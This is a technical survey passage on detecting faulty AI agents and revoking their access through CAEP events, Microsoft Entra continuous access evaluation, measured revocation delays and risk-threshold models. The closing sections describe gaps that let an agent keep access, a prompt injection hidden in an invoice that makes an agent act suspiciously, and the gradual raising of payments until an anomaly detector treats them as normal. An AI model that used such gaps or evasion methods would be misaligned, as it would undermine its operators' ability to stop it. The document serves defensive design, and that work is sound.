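### Risk-level-change: passing on a suspicion

A risk-level-change event gives the kind of subject, such as a user, a device or a session, and its current risk level, which must be LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. It should also give a reason. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale leave the calculation to the transmitter and set no common scale, so one company's HIGH may be another's MEDIUM. The event doesn't revoke anything, so a payment server that receives a HIGH rating for the purchasing agent has to decide whether to refuse payments, hold them for approval or allow them.

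The reason may not help much either. In the specification's example, the risk level falls from HIGH to LOW, and the reason given is that someone found the user's password in a data breach, which should raise the risk. This is probably a mistake in the example, but it suggests that a receiver should base automatic rules on the level and keep the reason for human readers.

### What the receiver does with an event

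CAEP events describe changes but don't specify how receivers must respond. Under the Shared Signals Framework, each deployment defines how its receivers handle events, from treating them as background information to mandatory enforcement. This makes a supplier more likely to accept events from its customers, because doing so doesn't give them direct control of its systems. It also lets receivers respond differently where there is good reason to, such as when a payment server reacts more strongly to a doubtful event than an invoice server does.

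It also means that the transmitter can't determine what effect its message had. A receiver's acknowledgment of a verification event shows that messages arrive and that the receiver can verify the signature, but not that the receiver will refuse the agent's next call.

Event messages also help only where both services take part. If a supplier's portal has no receiver, the agent's API key for it keeps working. Even when a stream is open, the framework lets a transmitter send some, all or none of the events about a subject, partly to protect private information. A receiver can therefore add a subject successfully and still get no events about it. Separate services generally need separate streams, so the purchasing agent could lose access to the ledger in two seconds but keep its access to payments because the payments stream is down.

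### The interoperability profile of July 2026

CAEP leaves so many choices open that two products can both follow it and still fail to work together. Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber (2026), in *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0*, propose a common minimum. The July 2026 draft requires transmitters to sign every event and to let receivers create, read, test and delete streams. It covers three uses: session revocation, credential change and device compliance change.

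A product can conform to the profile by supporting only one of the three uses. An identity provider that reports only device compliance and a ledger server that handles only session revocation would both conform, but they would have no event in common.

The profile includes neither token-claims-change nor risk-level-change. Both are part of CAEP 1.0, so two services can agree to use them, but a buyer can't assume that a conforming product supports either. Without them, a company that wants to narrow an agent's rights needs a workaround, because session-revoked ends all of the agent's access under the identity it names, including read access. The company can give the purchasing agent a separate identity for spending and send a session-revoked event for that identity alone. It can also revoke a certificate that the agent uses only for payments and report this with credential-change. API keys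 aren't on CAEP's list of credential types, but the two services may agree to add them.

An issue in the OpenID Foundation's *openid/sharedsignals* (2025) project called for the profile to define how receivers should behave, because the working group needed this for conformance tests. The July draft's section on receivers covers opening, testing and deleting streams. For session revocation, the draft requires implementations to support the event and the transmitter to give a reason for administrators. It doesn't require a receiver to refuse the agent's next request, and it sets no time limit, so a receiver could meet these requirements and only log the event.

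The draft is not final. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), public review began on July 27, but on September 15 the working group decided to make changes and restart the reviews. The two reviews take 15 and 60 days, and the original schedule included a two-week vote after them. A final version is therefore unlikely before mid-December 2026, and the changes could affect any of these points.

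### Naming one agent among many

The profile requires receivers to support subjects identified by email address and subjects identified by an issuer and the identifier it assigned. They need to accept opaque identifiers only in verification events. A conforming ledger server might therefore be unable to process the example event above, which uses an opaque identifier for a run of the agent.

The required formats work well when an attacker has taken over a person's account, because the company then wants to end all of that person's sessions. They work less well for an agent with parallel sessions. Suppose the purchasing agent has five runs, one for each region, and one starts paying the wrong supplier. If all five share an identifier, an event that names that identifier stops all of them. The company can give each run its own identifier under the company's issuer, which fits the second required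 format, but each run's tokens must then carry that identifier.

An agent that acts for the purchasing manager is harder to single out. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, puts the user in the token's subject field and the agent in a separate client field. An event that copies the issuer and subject from such a token identifies the manager, so it also ends the manager's own sessions. To reach only the agent, the event needs a subject that combines both identifiers, but the profile doesn't list combined subjects among its required formats.

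A single client identifier may also stand for a whole platform that runs many agents at once. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes an identifier for each running copy, which the authorization server would include in access tokens. An event could then identify one copy, if the transmitter and receiver agree on a format for the identifier. The profile also sets rules for recording delegation to sub-agents.

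### Proposals for agents in 2026

Kasselman and colleagues reuse CAEP's events and define none specifically for agents. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article about their draft, argues that the necessary standards already exist and that the remaining work is to combine them. The draft lets any participant, including the agent and its tools, subscribe to events. Recipients of a revocation notice must enforce the change "without undue delay" and stop using cached tokens. This goes further than CAEP and the profile, which leave the response open, but it sets no limit in seconds. An agent that subscribes could stop its work in an orderly way, but a misbehaving agent might ignore the event, so the resource servers need to receive it too. The WIMSE working group, which deals with identities for running programs, has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the draft's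 IETF page.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft by an Anthropic employee that does not state the company's position, concerns platforms that create and retire many agents for each customer. When a platform retires an agent, it stops signing the statements that the agent exchanges for access tokens, but there is not yet a signal to notify the authorization server that the agent is permanently gone. In Carleton's example, such a statement lasts five minutes. If the purchasing agent exchanged one at the last moment for an hour-long access token, it could keep working for 65 minutes and make 7,800 calls.

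### Which providers take part

The OpenID Foundation named Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters in 2025 but did not list the events that each one sends or accepts. Nine participants, including Google and IBM, showed implementations at a Gartner conference in London that year, according to Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real time digital identity security signals*. SailPoint, which sells identity management software, offers a transmitter that sends session revocation events when changes to an identity meet set conditions, according to its documentation, *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)*.

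A company that buys such a transmitter still needs receivers at the ledger and payment servers. It can test them by revoking a harmless agent's session and measuring how long each server takes to first refuse a call.

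## Microsoft's continuous access evaluation and its measured speed

Microsoft runs this kind of event-based system in Entra ID and calls it continuous access evaluation. It released a preview in October 2020 and the finished feature in January 2022. Entra ID is the transmitter, and the receivers are Microsoft's own services, such as Exchange Online for email, SharePoint Online for files and Teams for chat. Microsoft bases the system on CAEP, but the messages travel between its own servers, where customers can't observe them. According to Insinuator, outsiders have to infer how the system works from the contents of tokens and how services respond to a token after something has changed.

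### From the event to the refusal

Suppose the company keeps its invoices in SharePoint Online, and the purchasing agent reads them on behalf of the purchasing manager. Microsoft's documented revocation flow, adapted to this case, has six steps.

1. The agent's client asks Entra ID for a SharePoint token. In the request it declares that it can handle a claims challenge, which is a refusal that tells the client to discard its cached token and ask for a new one.
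2. Entra ID applies the company's access policies and issues the token.
3. An administrator revokes all of the manager's refresh tokens, and Entra ID sends a notice of this to SharePoint.
4. The agent requests another invoice. SharePoint validates the token as usual, then checks whether it has received a revocation event for the manager.
5. SharePoint finds the event and refuses the request with status code 401 and a claims challenge.
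6. The client bypasses its cache and sends its refresh token to Entra ID together with the challenge. Entra ID evaluates all the conditions again and asks the manager to sign in.

The agent loses access at step 5, even though its token hasn't expired. Legitimate clients used to reuse a cached token until it expired, so the service sends a claims challenge to keep them from presenting one it no longer accepts. If the manager has only changed a password, the agent can continue after one new sign-in, but an agent working at 3 a.m. has to wait until the manager can sign in.

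Five kinds of critical event trigger a notice:

- an administrator deletes or disables the user's account
- someone changes or resets the user's password
- an administrator turns on multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) for the user
- an administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens
- Entra ID Protection, Microsoft's risk monitor, rates the user as high risk

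The list has gaps in practice. According to Insinuator, the multifactor event occurs only when administrators use an older setting that they turn on for each user, so a company that requires multifactor authentication through its access policies will almost never trigger it. The risk event requires a more expensive license. All five events also apply to the user's whole account, so none of them can revoke the agent's permission to spend without also revoking its permission to read.

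A service can enforce location rules without waiting for a notice from Entra ID. Exchange Online, SharePoint Online, Teams and Microsoft Graph (a common interface to data across Microsoft's services) keep their own copies of important access policies. If a policy allows access only from the company's network, the service checks the address of each request against its copy and refuses requests from anywhere else.

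### Fifteen minutes and 28 hours

Microsoft aims for critical events to take effect in near real time, but warns that they can take up to 15 minutes to reach every service. It says it enforces location rules instantly.

In sessions with continuous access evaluation, a notice can end an access token's use before it expires, so Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours instead of the default hour. It ignores any shorter lifetime a customer has set through token lifetime policies. Microsoft chose the longer lifetime for stability, since a ten-minute outage would cut off about one in 168 clients with 28-hour tokens, compared with about one in six with hour-long tokens.

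### What ERNW measured

The security firm ERNW tested how many of Microsoft's services support continuous access evaluation and how fast those services respond. Insinuator published the results in September 2026.

ERNW measured coverage with five Microsoft client programs that can reach many services. For every known Microsoft resource, a script requested a token, declared that the client could handle claims challenges, and checked the returned token for a value confirming that the resource supported them. The script obtained tokens for 780 resources. The tokens for 40 resources were encrypted, and those for 33 of the remaining 740 (4.5%) contained the value.

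The percentage counts a little-used internal service the same as Exchange Online, so it understates how much everyday office work the feature covers. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, through which customers create and delete cloud servers; Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys; Azure Storage; or Intune, which manages employees' devices. These omissions matter more for agents, because an agent that looks after a company's cloud systems would do much of its work in services like these.

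To test speed, ERNW triggered eight documented events in each of the four services that Microsoft's main documentation names. It measured each combination three times, for 96 measurements in all, by sending a request every 10 seconds until the service returned a 401.

| Service | Time from the event to the first refusal |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams | mostly 10–40 seconds |
| Exchange Online | often up to 5 minutes, even after a password reset or an administrator's revocation |
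| Microsoft Graph | from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event |
| All four, for network location rules | 0 seconds in every measurement |

High user risk was the slowest event, often taking two to five minutes even in the services that were otherwise fast. Entra ID Protection has to calculate the risk before Entra ID can notify the services. It isn't clear whether this figure applies to SharePoint Online, which, according to Microsoft's documentation, does not support risk events.

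These results fit Microsoft's limit of 15 minutes, and most are well inside it. But ERNW warns that three measurements per combination show only typical behavior, not a guaranteed maximum. If one revocation in ten took far longer, three measurements would miss the slow ones 73% of the time. The polling interval also makes the short times imprecise, since a service that responded after one second could be recorded as taking 10. A company that needs a dependable upper limit should therefore plan for 15 minutes, in which an agent making two calls a second could make 1,800 calls.

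In an earlier test, Fabian Bader, a security specialist whom Insinuator cites, ran 15 scenarios on Microsoft Graph, once each, with and without continuous access evaluation. Graph stopped accepting ordinary tokens early too in some scenarios, including when an account was deleted or disabled. Graph may therefore have another way to detect these changes, although single runs can't establish how reliable it is.

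The immediate location checks have exceptions too. A company's traffic sometimes reaches Entra ID from one IP address and SharePoint from another. If the first is allowed and the second is forbidden, Entra ID issues a one-hour token for which SharePoint skips the address check, so that people on complicated networks can keep working. Administrators can remove this exception with a stricter setting, which Microsoft offers as a preview. The checks also stop being immediate if the location rules contain more than 5,000 address ranges or name countries instead of addresses.

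### Protection depends on what the client requests

A token has this protection only if the client requests it. ERNW examined the traffic of Microsoft's own programs and found that they regularly requested ordinary tokens from services that support continuous access evaluation. The service can't require a protected token. Microsoft presumably leaves the choice to the client because older programs would fail if they received a claims challenge they couldn't handle.

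Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives the same explanation but argues that, more than four years after the feature's release, Microsoft's programs should use protected tokens whenever they can.

A company that writes its purchasing agent's software can have the agent request protected tokens every time, but a company that buys the agent depends on the supplier to do this. In either case, Entra ID's sign-in log records whether each token was protected, and an administrator can filter the log to find those that weren't. ERNW also advises customers to use token protection, which ties refresh tokens to one device so that a thief can't use them elsewhere.

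### Group and policy changes can take a day

Administrators who want to narrow an agent's access without ending it often change an access policy or remove an account from a group. Microsoft warns that these changes may not take effect for up to a day, because Entra ID has to copy them to services such as Exchange Online and SharePoint Online. Microsoft has reduced the delay to two hours for some policy updates. Disabling the account is faster, taking at most 15 minutes according to Microsoft.

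Long token lifetimes probably make this worse. With an hour-long token, Entra ID would apply the new policy when the client renews within the hour. A client with a 28-hour token may not need to renew until the next day, so the change has to reach the agent through the service's copy of the policy. For this kind of change, an agent could keep its old access longer with continuous access evaluation than without it.

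Removing someone from a group or role isn't on the list of critical events. ERNW did not test these changes and considers it an open question whether a service takes them into account before the agent's current token expires.

Microsoft's workaround is to make the change and then either revoke the user's refresh tokens or end the user's session from the profile page. This triggers a critical event, and the client has to return to Entra ID, which applies the new rules. If the agent acts for the purchasing manager, the manager also has to sign in again.

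Briefly disabling the account would be a poor substitute because SharePoint Online and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognize that an administrator has re-enabled an account, and Exchange Online typically takes 35 to 40 minutes.

### Which agents the system covers

Microsoft designed continuous access evaluation for people and later extended part of it to programs, whose identities it calls workload identities. A program that signs in as itself uses a service principal, which is the program's entry in its organization's directory.

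According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, as of April 2026, the feature covers service principals only when they send requests to Microsoft Graph. Three events trigger revocation: an administrator disables the service principal, an administrator deletes it, or Entra ID Protection rates it as high risk. None is equivalent to revoking a user's refresh tokens, so an administrator can't make the program renew its token under new rules without disabling its service principal.

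The feature excludes managed identities, for which Azure handles the keys so that developers never deal with a secret. A company that follows good practice by keeping secrets out of its agent's code may therefore be unable to revoke the agent's access before the token expires.

| How the agent gets access | What can stop it before its token expires |
|---|---|
| On behalf of a user | the user's critical events, if the client and the service both support them |
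| Service principal of an in-house application | disabling, deletion or high risk, for requests to Microsoft Graph |
| Managed identity | no event from this system |
| Agent identity in Entra ID | no documented event; a policy can block new tokens |
| User account for an agent | Microsoft's agent guidance gives only a block on new tokens, for all such accounts together |
| API key | nothing in Entra ID |

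Entra ID now gives AI agents a special type of identity called an agent identity. The workload page doesn't mention agent identities and lists only the service principals of a company's own business applications as supported. Agent identities appear in the same sign-in log as service principals, which suggests they might be supported too, but an operator should test this before relying on it.

Conditional Access, the part of Entra ID that applies access policies, can only block an agent identity from getting new tokens. A separate Microsoft overview lists session controls and location conditions as unsupported for these agents, so the instant location checks in ERNW's tests are not available for agents that use their own identity. For an agent acting on behalf of the purchasing manager, Microsoft says the network condition refers to where the manager signs in, not where the agent runs.

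A single block can cover many agents. Every agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template that defines its configuration, and a policy assigned to the blueprint applies to all agents made from it, including later ones. If the purchasing agent and its sub-agent share a blueprint, one policy stops both from getting new tokens. But their current tokens keep working unless the resource server also receives a notice.

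The company's own ledger server can't receive Entra ID's notices, because Microsoft offers no public interface through which other companies' services, or a customer's own, could subscribe to them. Microsoft does offer Universal CAE as part of Global Secure Access, a network service through which customers can route their traffic. Universal CAE protects the token that a client uses to reach the network service, so a revocation can block the route to the ledger without involving the ledger server. This helps only if the agent's traffic goes through Global Secure Access. The protection is also "opportunistic" by default, in Microsoft's word, and administrators have to turn on strict enforcement to require it.

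Continuous access evaluation also doesn't cover guest accounts. If an outside accountant has a guest account and uses an agent to read the company's invoices, disabling the account won't cut off the agent as quickly as it would an employee's.

### Changes since the summer of 2026

Microsoft has been extending continuous access evaluation to more services, and in January 2026 it began adding Power Platform, its tools for building business applications. Until then, according to Microsoft, a user whose access had been revoked could keep using Power Platform for up to an hour by default. An August notice, reproduced by itelio, announces general availability for Dataverse, the database behind those applications, with the rollout to government clouds and China due to finish by mid-September. The notice covers people who sign in interactively, so a ledger agent that writes to Dataverse overnight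 under its own identity would not benefit.

In early September, Microsoft also updated its guidance on service principals. Risky apps can lose their access tokens within minutes, but this protection still applies only to supported workload identities that request it (Collab365, *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes*, 2026).

A larger change may follow from *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, an October 19 announcement by Abdo (2026), the Microsoft vice president responsible for identity. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* describes Microsoft's plan for Dynamic Conditional Access, which would let policies respond to an agent's behavior while it runs. For example, a policy could remove an agent's write access but still let it read files. A companion feature, Dynamic Permissions, would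 give an agent only the rights it needs for an approved task. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the* (2026) reports that these rights can shrink or expire while the employee keeps theirs.

Neither account reports how fast any of this happens. Bradley (2026) tried the preview of Dynamic Permissions on November 17 and found that it didn't support many resource types (*How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*). For some applications it displayed only "Unable to check".

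In its December round-up, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of time-limited assignments for application roles. A right to approve payments, for example, could expire automatically after an hour. However, role changes are not yet among the critical events, so a token issued during that hour might keep the role until the token expires.

### Whether 28-hour tokens are worth the risk

Microsoft claims that longer tokens make applications more stable "without affecting security posture". ERNW objects that this is true only if notices cover every relevant event and take effect immediately, and its tests found that they do neither. If someone steals a protected token and none of the listed critical events occurs, the thief can use it for up to 28 hours instead of 90 minutes. Office 365 IT Pros also doubts that longer lifetimes are necessarily good.

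By a rough calculation, 28-hour tokens with notices have a lower average latency than ordinary hour-long tokens without them only if more than about 97% of withdrawals trigger a notice. This assumes that a notice takes five minutes to stop a token, which is at the slow end of ERNW's results, and that a withdrawal without a notice has to wait for the token to expire. That wait averages 14 hours, or 840 minutes, for a 28-hour token and 30 minutes for an hour-long one. If p is the share of withdrawals that trigger a notice, the average latency of the long tokens in minutes is 5p + 840(1 − p).

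Microsoft can reasonably answer that an administrator can handle these cases by revoking the user's refresh tokens, which continuous access evaluation treats as a critical event. The long token lifetime does harm when nobody knows to revoke them, such as when a thief uses a copied token unnoticed or an administrator removes a role and assumes that is enough.

A service can also receive notices while its tokens still expire after an hour, which is a better combination that the comparison leaves out. Notices then stop the agent within minutes in the cases they cover, and expiry limits how long it keeps access in the others. Most of the services in ERNW's sample already work this way, since only 7 of the 33 that support continuous access evaluation issued tokens with the longer lifetime. For those seven, ERNW recommends that companies restore the standard 60 to 90 minutes, which they can do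 by setting any sign-in frequency in their access policy.

This setting is available for an agent acting on behalf of the purchasing manager, because the manager's policies apply, but not for agent identities. Service principals can also have long-lived tokens, which last 24 hours according to Microsoft's project notes, *Conditional Access (CA)*. A company can turn off continuous access evaluation for a particular workload identity, but then loses both the notices and the long token lifetime.

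For the purchasing agent, ERNW has the better argument. Stability matters less for an agent than for employees, because an agent can usually wait out a short outage, and a late invoice harms the company much less than giving a token thief an extra day of access.

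## Deciding from risk when to cut access

Revoking an agent's access first requires a decision to do so. Software can make that decision faster than a person can, but it relies on indirect evidence, such as an unusual payment, so it will sometimes cut off an agent that has done nothing wrong. Much of the theory about when such evidence justifies refusing access comes from the handling of military secrets.

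### RAdAC: weighing risk against need

Risk-adaptable access control (RAdAC) estimates the risk of each request instead of applying fixed rules. McGraw (2009) presented it for the US National Security Agency in *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, at a workshop the agency sponsored with NIST, the US standards institute. A concept paper, *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, begins with field commanders, who sometimes share classified information under poor security conditions because withholding it could do more harm. It describes seven steps.

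1. The system estimates the risk of granting the request from the people, the equipment and the surroundings involved, and from the value and access history of the information.
2. It compares the estimate with the level that the policy accepts.
3. If the risk is acceptable, the policy determines whether the requester must also show a need. If not, the system grants access.
4. If the risk is too high, the policy determines whether need may outweigh it. If not, the system refuses.
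5. The system assesses the need, for example from the requester's role or location, or by asking another person to confirm it.
6. It compares the need with the policy and grants or refuses access.
7. It stores the decision and the reasons, which help to improve later decisions.

The policy can also change with the situation. An organization might tighten the rules when its network is under attack, or let troops under fire get information regardless of the risk.

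RAdAC returns a decision on one request, but the purchasing agent sends a request for every action, so refusing the next one has the same effect as revocation. The assessment of need could keep the agent running at the end of the month, when stopping payments would be expensive, but an attacker could also fake that need. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) argues that information an agent finds while working can inform a decision without granting any authority. A line in an invoice claiming that the director has approved an urgent payment therefore shouldn't count as evidence of need, but a confirmation from the director could.

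The concept paper suggests Bayesian probability or fuzzy set theory for assessing risk but gives no formula. It requires nearly every decision to be instantaneous.

### Fuzzy multi-level security: putting a number on risk

Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, worked out such a formula at IBM and the US Department of Defense. They define risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its value. Their model builds on multi-level security, in which each person has a clearance and each document has a sensitivity level. The classical rule in effect treats a leak as impossible if the clearance is at least as high as the sensitivity, and as certain otherwise. Cheng and colleagues replace this jump with a curve:

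```
TI = a^(o − s) / (m − o)
P1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(TI − mid)))
```

Here s is the person's clearance, o is the document's sensitivity, and TI is a "temptation index". P1 is the probability that the person gives in to temptation and leaks the document. The constant m is a sensitivity so high that no machine should make the decision, while k and mid set the slope and midpoint of the curve. A document's value is a^o, so with a = 10 each level is worth ten times as much as the one below.

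A second probability, P2, covers accidental disclosure and is higher for people with little need for the subject matter. The total probability is P1 + P2 − P1P2. The table below sets P2 to zero and uses the constants from the paper's worked example (a = 10, m = 11, k = 1, mid = 3) for a level 5 document worth 100,000 units.

| Clearance | TI | P1 | Risk in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 5.6% | 5,600 |
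| 4 | 1.7 | 21% | 21,000 |
| 3 | 17 | almost 100% | 100,000 |

The system allows requests whose risk is below a soft boundary and refuses those above a hard boundary. Between the two, it allows access with safeguards, such as closer auditing. With boundaries at 10,000 and 50,000 units, the person with clearance 4 could read the document, but the system would deduct the 11,000 units above the soft boundary from that person's risk budget. These budgets limit the total risk the organization takes.

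The formulas don't transfer directly to AI agents. IBM's prototype applied the fuzzy rules only to people and kept programs under strict ones. A clearance measures how far an organization trusts a person to resist temptation, but the purchasing agent is more likely to go wrong because of a misleading invoice. *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, 2010) also addresses labels that may be uncertain or change over time.

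The bands and the budget are easier to reuse. Individually permitted accesses can add up to more than anyone intended to allow, and Surapani and colleagues list limits on this aggregation among the unsolved problems of agent authorization. A risk budget provides such a limit because every risky action uses up some of it.

### Usage control: checking a right while it is in use

Deciding at each request doesn't cover an action that continues for a long time after one request, such as an hour-long download from the ledger. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, therefore allow checks both before and during use. Their model has three kinds of check:

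- **Authorizations** depend on attributes of the user and the object. The purchasing agent might need enough money left in its monthly budget.
- **Obligations** are things somebody must do. A clerk might have to confirm every 30 minutes that the agent should continue.
- **Conditions** concern the surroundings, such as whether the system is under attack.

Some attributes change through use. Each payment reduces the remaining budget, which can cause a later check to fail. Park and Sandhu write the rule for ending a right during use as

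```
stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)
```

The system stops subject s from using right r on object o if the ongoing authorization check, onA, fails for the current attributes of s and o. Otherwise, the use continues. The model assumes the requirement holds at every moment but leaves the timing of the actual checks to whoever builds the system.

*Specifying a Usage Control System* describes continuous authorization as considerably harder to specify than a single decision, partly because several uses can overlap. Two runs of the purchasing agent could both read a remaining budget of $5,000 and each spend $4,000, unless the system reserves the money before each payment. Developers can try the usage control model in Casbin, an open-source authorization library. Casbin's *Usage Control (UCON)* describes it as an extension separate from the core library.

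### The policy engine, the policy administrator and the enforcement point

A zero-trust system does not trust a request merely because it comes from inside the company's network. The standard description is NIST's Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which assigns access decisions and their enforcement to different components. It splits the decision point in two, whereas an earlier NIST report, *A Report on the Privilege (Access) Management Workshop* (2010), had only a decision point and an enforcement point.

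The policy engine grants, denies or revokes access based on the company's policy and outside information, such as threat intelligence, according to a summary of the standard by Axiomatics, which sells authorization software. The policy administrator then instructs the enforcement point, which opens, monitors and ends the connection, according to ColorTokens' *Zero Trust Architecture*. For the purchasing agent, a risk service could be the policy engine and the payment server the enforcement point. The engine's decision has no effect until the administrator's instruction reaches the payment server. With CAEP's risk-level-change event, the payment server receives only a rating, so it needs its own policy engine.

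The engine's trust algorithm can require a request to meet fixed criteria or combine the evidence into a score. It can also evaluate each request on its own or take earlier requests into account, as SecurityWeek reports. Taking earlier requests into account matters when an agent makes 40 payments of $100 to a new supplier, since each payment may look ordinary by itself.

### A threshold for each right

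When to cut access depends on the loss from each kind of mistake as well as the risk score. Let p be the probability that the agent is faulty, L the loss if a faulty agent continues, and C the loss from interrupting a sound one.

Suppose the agent is unsound with probability p. Letting it continue has an expected loss of pL, where L is the company's loss if the agent is unsound. Cutting its access right has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, where C is the loss from cutting off a sound agent. Cutting has the lower expected loss when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L).

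Suppose a wrongful interruption costs $200 in staff time and late work. The last two columns show the expected costs when p is 10%.

| Right | L | Threshold | Cost of continuing | Cost of cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $5,000 | 4% | $500 | $180 |
| Reading invoices | $50 | 80% | $5 | $180 |

With a 10% chance of a fault, the company should withdraw the agent's right to spend but not its right to read. Each right needs its own threshold, because a single threshold for the whole agent would stop spending too late or reading too soon. The harm from a wrongful interruption can also differ between rights.

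L includes only the loss that a cut can still prevent, so the threshold depends on revocation latency. If revocation takes 15 minutes and $3,000 of the $5,000 would be gone by then, L falls to $2,000 and the threshold rises to 9%.

### What the threshold rule leaves out

The rule treats p and L as known, but both have to be estimated. Random error in p does limited harm because the expected costs are proportional to p and 1 − p, so an estimate that is right on average is enough. A consistent bias does more harm. If a detector reports 3% whenever the true probability is 10%, the company keeps spending open at an expected cost of $500, when cutting it off would have an expected cost of $180. L may be even harder to estimate, because rare large losses can dominate its average. The threshold falls from 29% to 0.4% as the average loss rises from $500 to $50,000.

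The rule also covers only one agent at a time. If 100 agents run on the same model, a bad update can make them all faulty at once. The company may be able to absorb one loss of $5,000 but not 100 in the same night. Evidence against one agent should therefore raise p for the others. False alarms can be correlated too, and wrongly cutting off all 100 agents at once may cost far more than $20,000 because no other agent is left to take over the work.

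Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely during a run. If an agent makes two calls a second, a detector that checks every call makes 7,200 checks an hour. If the detector wrongly flags one check in 10,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that is working properly has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within an hour. A company should therefore measure false alarms per run as well as per check.

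Finally, the rule compares only continuing and cutting. Holding a payment while a clerk looks at it may be cheaper than either.

### Agent risk signals in 2026

Identity providers have less evidence about agents than about people. An agent may get its tokens without a user's sign-in, so Microsoft can't rely on the device, location and multifactor signals it uses for employees. Its Entra ID Protection service instead learns an agent's normal behavior and looks for departures from it. Microsoft lists five signals, but most can also have an innocent cause.

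| Signal | Possible innocent cause for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to reach unfamiliar resources | the company has moved its invoices to a new store |
| Sign-ins rise sharply | month-end requires 20 extra runs |
| Access attempts fail | an administrator has just narrowed the agent's rights |
| A risky user signs in and delegates to the agent | the purchasing manager is traveling |
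| An administrator confirms that the agent is compromised | the administrator has selected the wrong agent |

These signals describe how the agent signs in and what it tries to reach. An agent that uses its normal access to pay the wrong supplier might not trigger any of the automatic ones. The payment server would have to report evidence of the problem, such as a first payment to a new bank account.

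As of May 2026, all of Microsoft's agent detections were "offline", meaning Microsoft calculates them after the activity instead of during sign-in. The results feed into Conditional Access, which can only block new tokens for agent identities, so an agent keeps its access through the detection delay and then until its current token expires.

Anomaly detection can flag legitimate agents, since they can also behave unusually. Microsoft's reason for rating the effect of risk-based blocking on users as low, that "legitimate agents are unaffected", is therefore too strong for this method. To apply the threshold rule, a company needs to know the detector's detection rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose one run in 1,000 is faulty, and the detector flags 90% of faulty runs and 1% of sound ones. In 10,000 runs it raises 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so a flagged run has about an 8% chance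 of being faulty. That chance is high enough to justify withdrawing the agent's permission to spend in the example above, but far too low to justify withdrawing its permission to read.

The company can measure false alarms by letting the detector run without blocking anything. If none of 300 independent, fault-free runs triggers an alarm, the false alarm rate is probably below 1%. Measuring how often the detector catches faults is harder because it requires real faults or realistic staged ones.

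### Opaque and poorly calibrated scores

A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 4% of the runs it rates at 4% turn out to be faulty. A rating such as "medium" doesn't correspond to a probability until someone compares it with outcomes, and companies have few confirmed agent failures to compare it with. If 2 of the last 50 medium alerts were real, the best estimate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%, a range that includes the threshold for spending.

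Cheng and colleagues reply that every access policy is a guess about future behavior, and that quantifying the risk makes the guess explicit. Their method requires only that a higher risk index never gets a lower probability, so administrators can adjust the probabilities as they gain experience. This is a good argument for scores over fixed rules, but it doesn't justify fully automatic cuts near the threshold, because a correct ranking shows which agent to investigate first but not whether the probability is 2% or 10%.

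An opaque risk rating also makes mistakes harder to correct. Microsoft lists an agent as risky after a single risk event and shows its risk state, level, type and sponsors. To correct a mistaken rating, an operator also needs to know which event caused it and what the agent was doing. For payments, a company can avoid part of this problem by using explicit rules, such as refusing to pay a bank account whose details changed within the past day. Staff can understand and test that rule, but an attacker who learns it can wait until the day has passed.

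### Provoking a shutdown

If a system cuts an agent's access for suspicious behavior, an attacker can stop the agent by making it look suspicious. An attacker might hide an instruction in an invoice telling the purchasing agent to open files it has no right to read, and the failed attempts would raise its risk. One of Park and Sandhu's examples has a similar weakness. At most ten users may use an object at once, and when an eleventh arrives, the system stops whoever started first. An attacker who can open ten more sessions can therefore force out a purchasing agent that is already connected.

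An agent that obeys hidden instructions has a real fault, so withdrawing its right to spend is probably correct even if the attacker wanted that result. But failed requests that an attacker sends in the agent's name don't show a fault in the agent. The detector should give little weight to requests without a valid credential, since anybody can send them. Separate thresholds for payments and invoice reading also leave the attacker less to gain, because a successful trick may stop only the payments. Cutting off one run instead of every agent from the same blueprint limits the damage further, unless there is evidence of a shared fault.

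Attackers may also do the opposite and try to keep a faulty agent's score low. If the detector automatically updates what it treats as normal behavior, they could increase payments gradually until large ones look ordinary. A fixed spending limit doesn't have this weakness. Cheng and colleagues warn that the risk system could attract sophisticated attackers, so the company has to protect it at least as well as the payment server.

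### When operators switch the control off

According to Cheng and colleagues, people often subvert an access policy because it conflicts with their legitimate needs. The detector in the earlier example gives staff a reason to do this, because they see eleven wrongful cuts for each correct one, even though the control saves money overall. If the company makes 10,000 runs a year, cutting spending access at every alarm prevents $45,000 of losses and costs about $20,000 in wrongful interruptions, a net saving of about $25,000.

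The company can include in C the risk that staff will disable the control. Suppose that each wrongful cut has a 2% chance of causing this, and that the company would then lose a year's benefit. This raises C by $500 to $700, and the spending threshold to 12%. An alarm that indicates an 8% chance of a fault then no longer justifies an automatic cut. The company would need a second piece of evidence or a more accurate detector.

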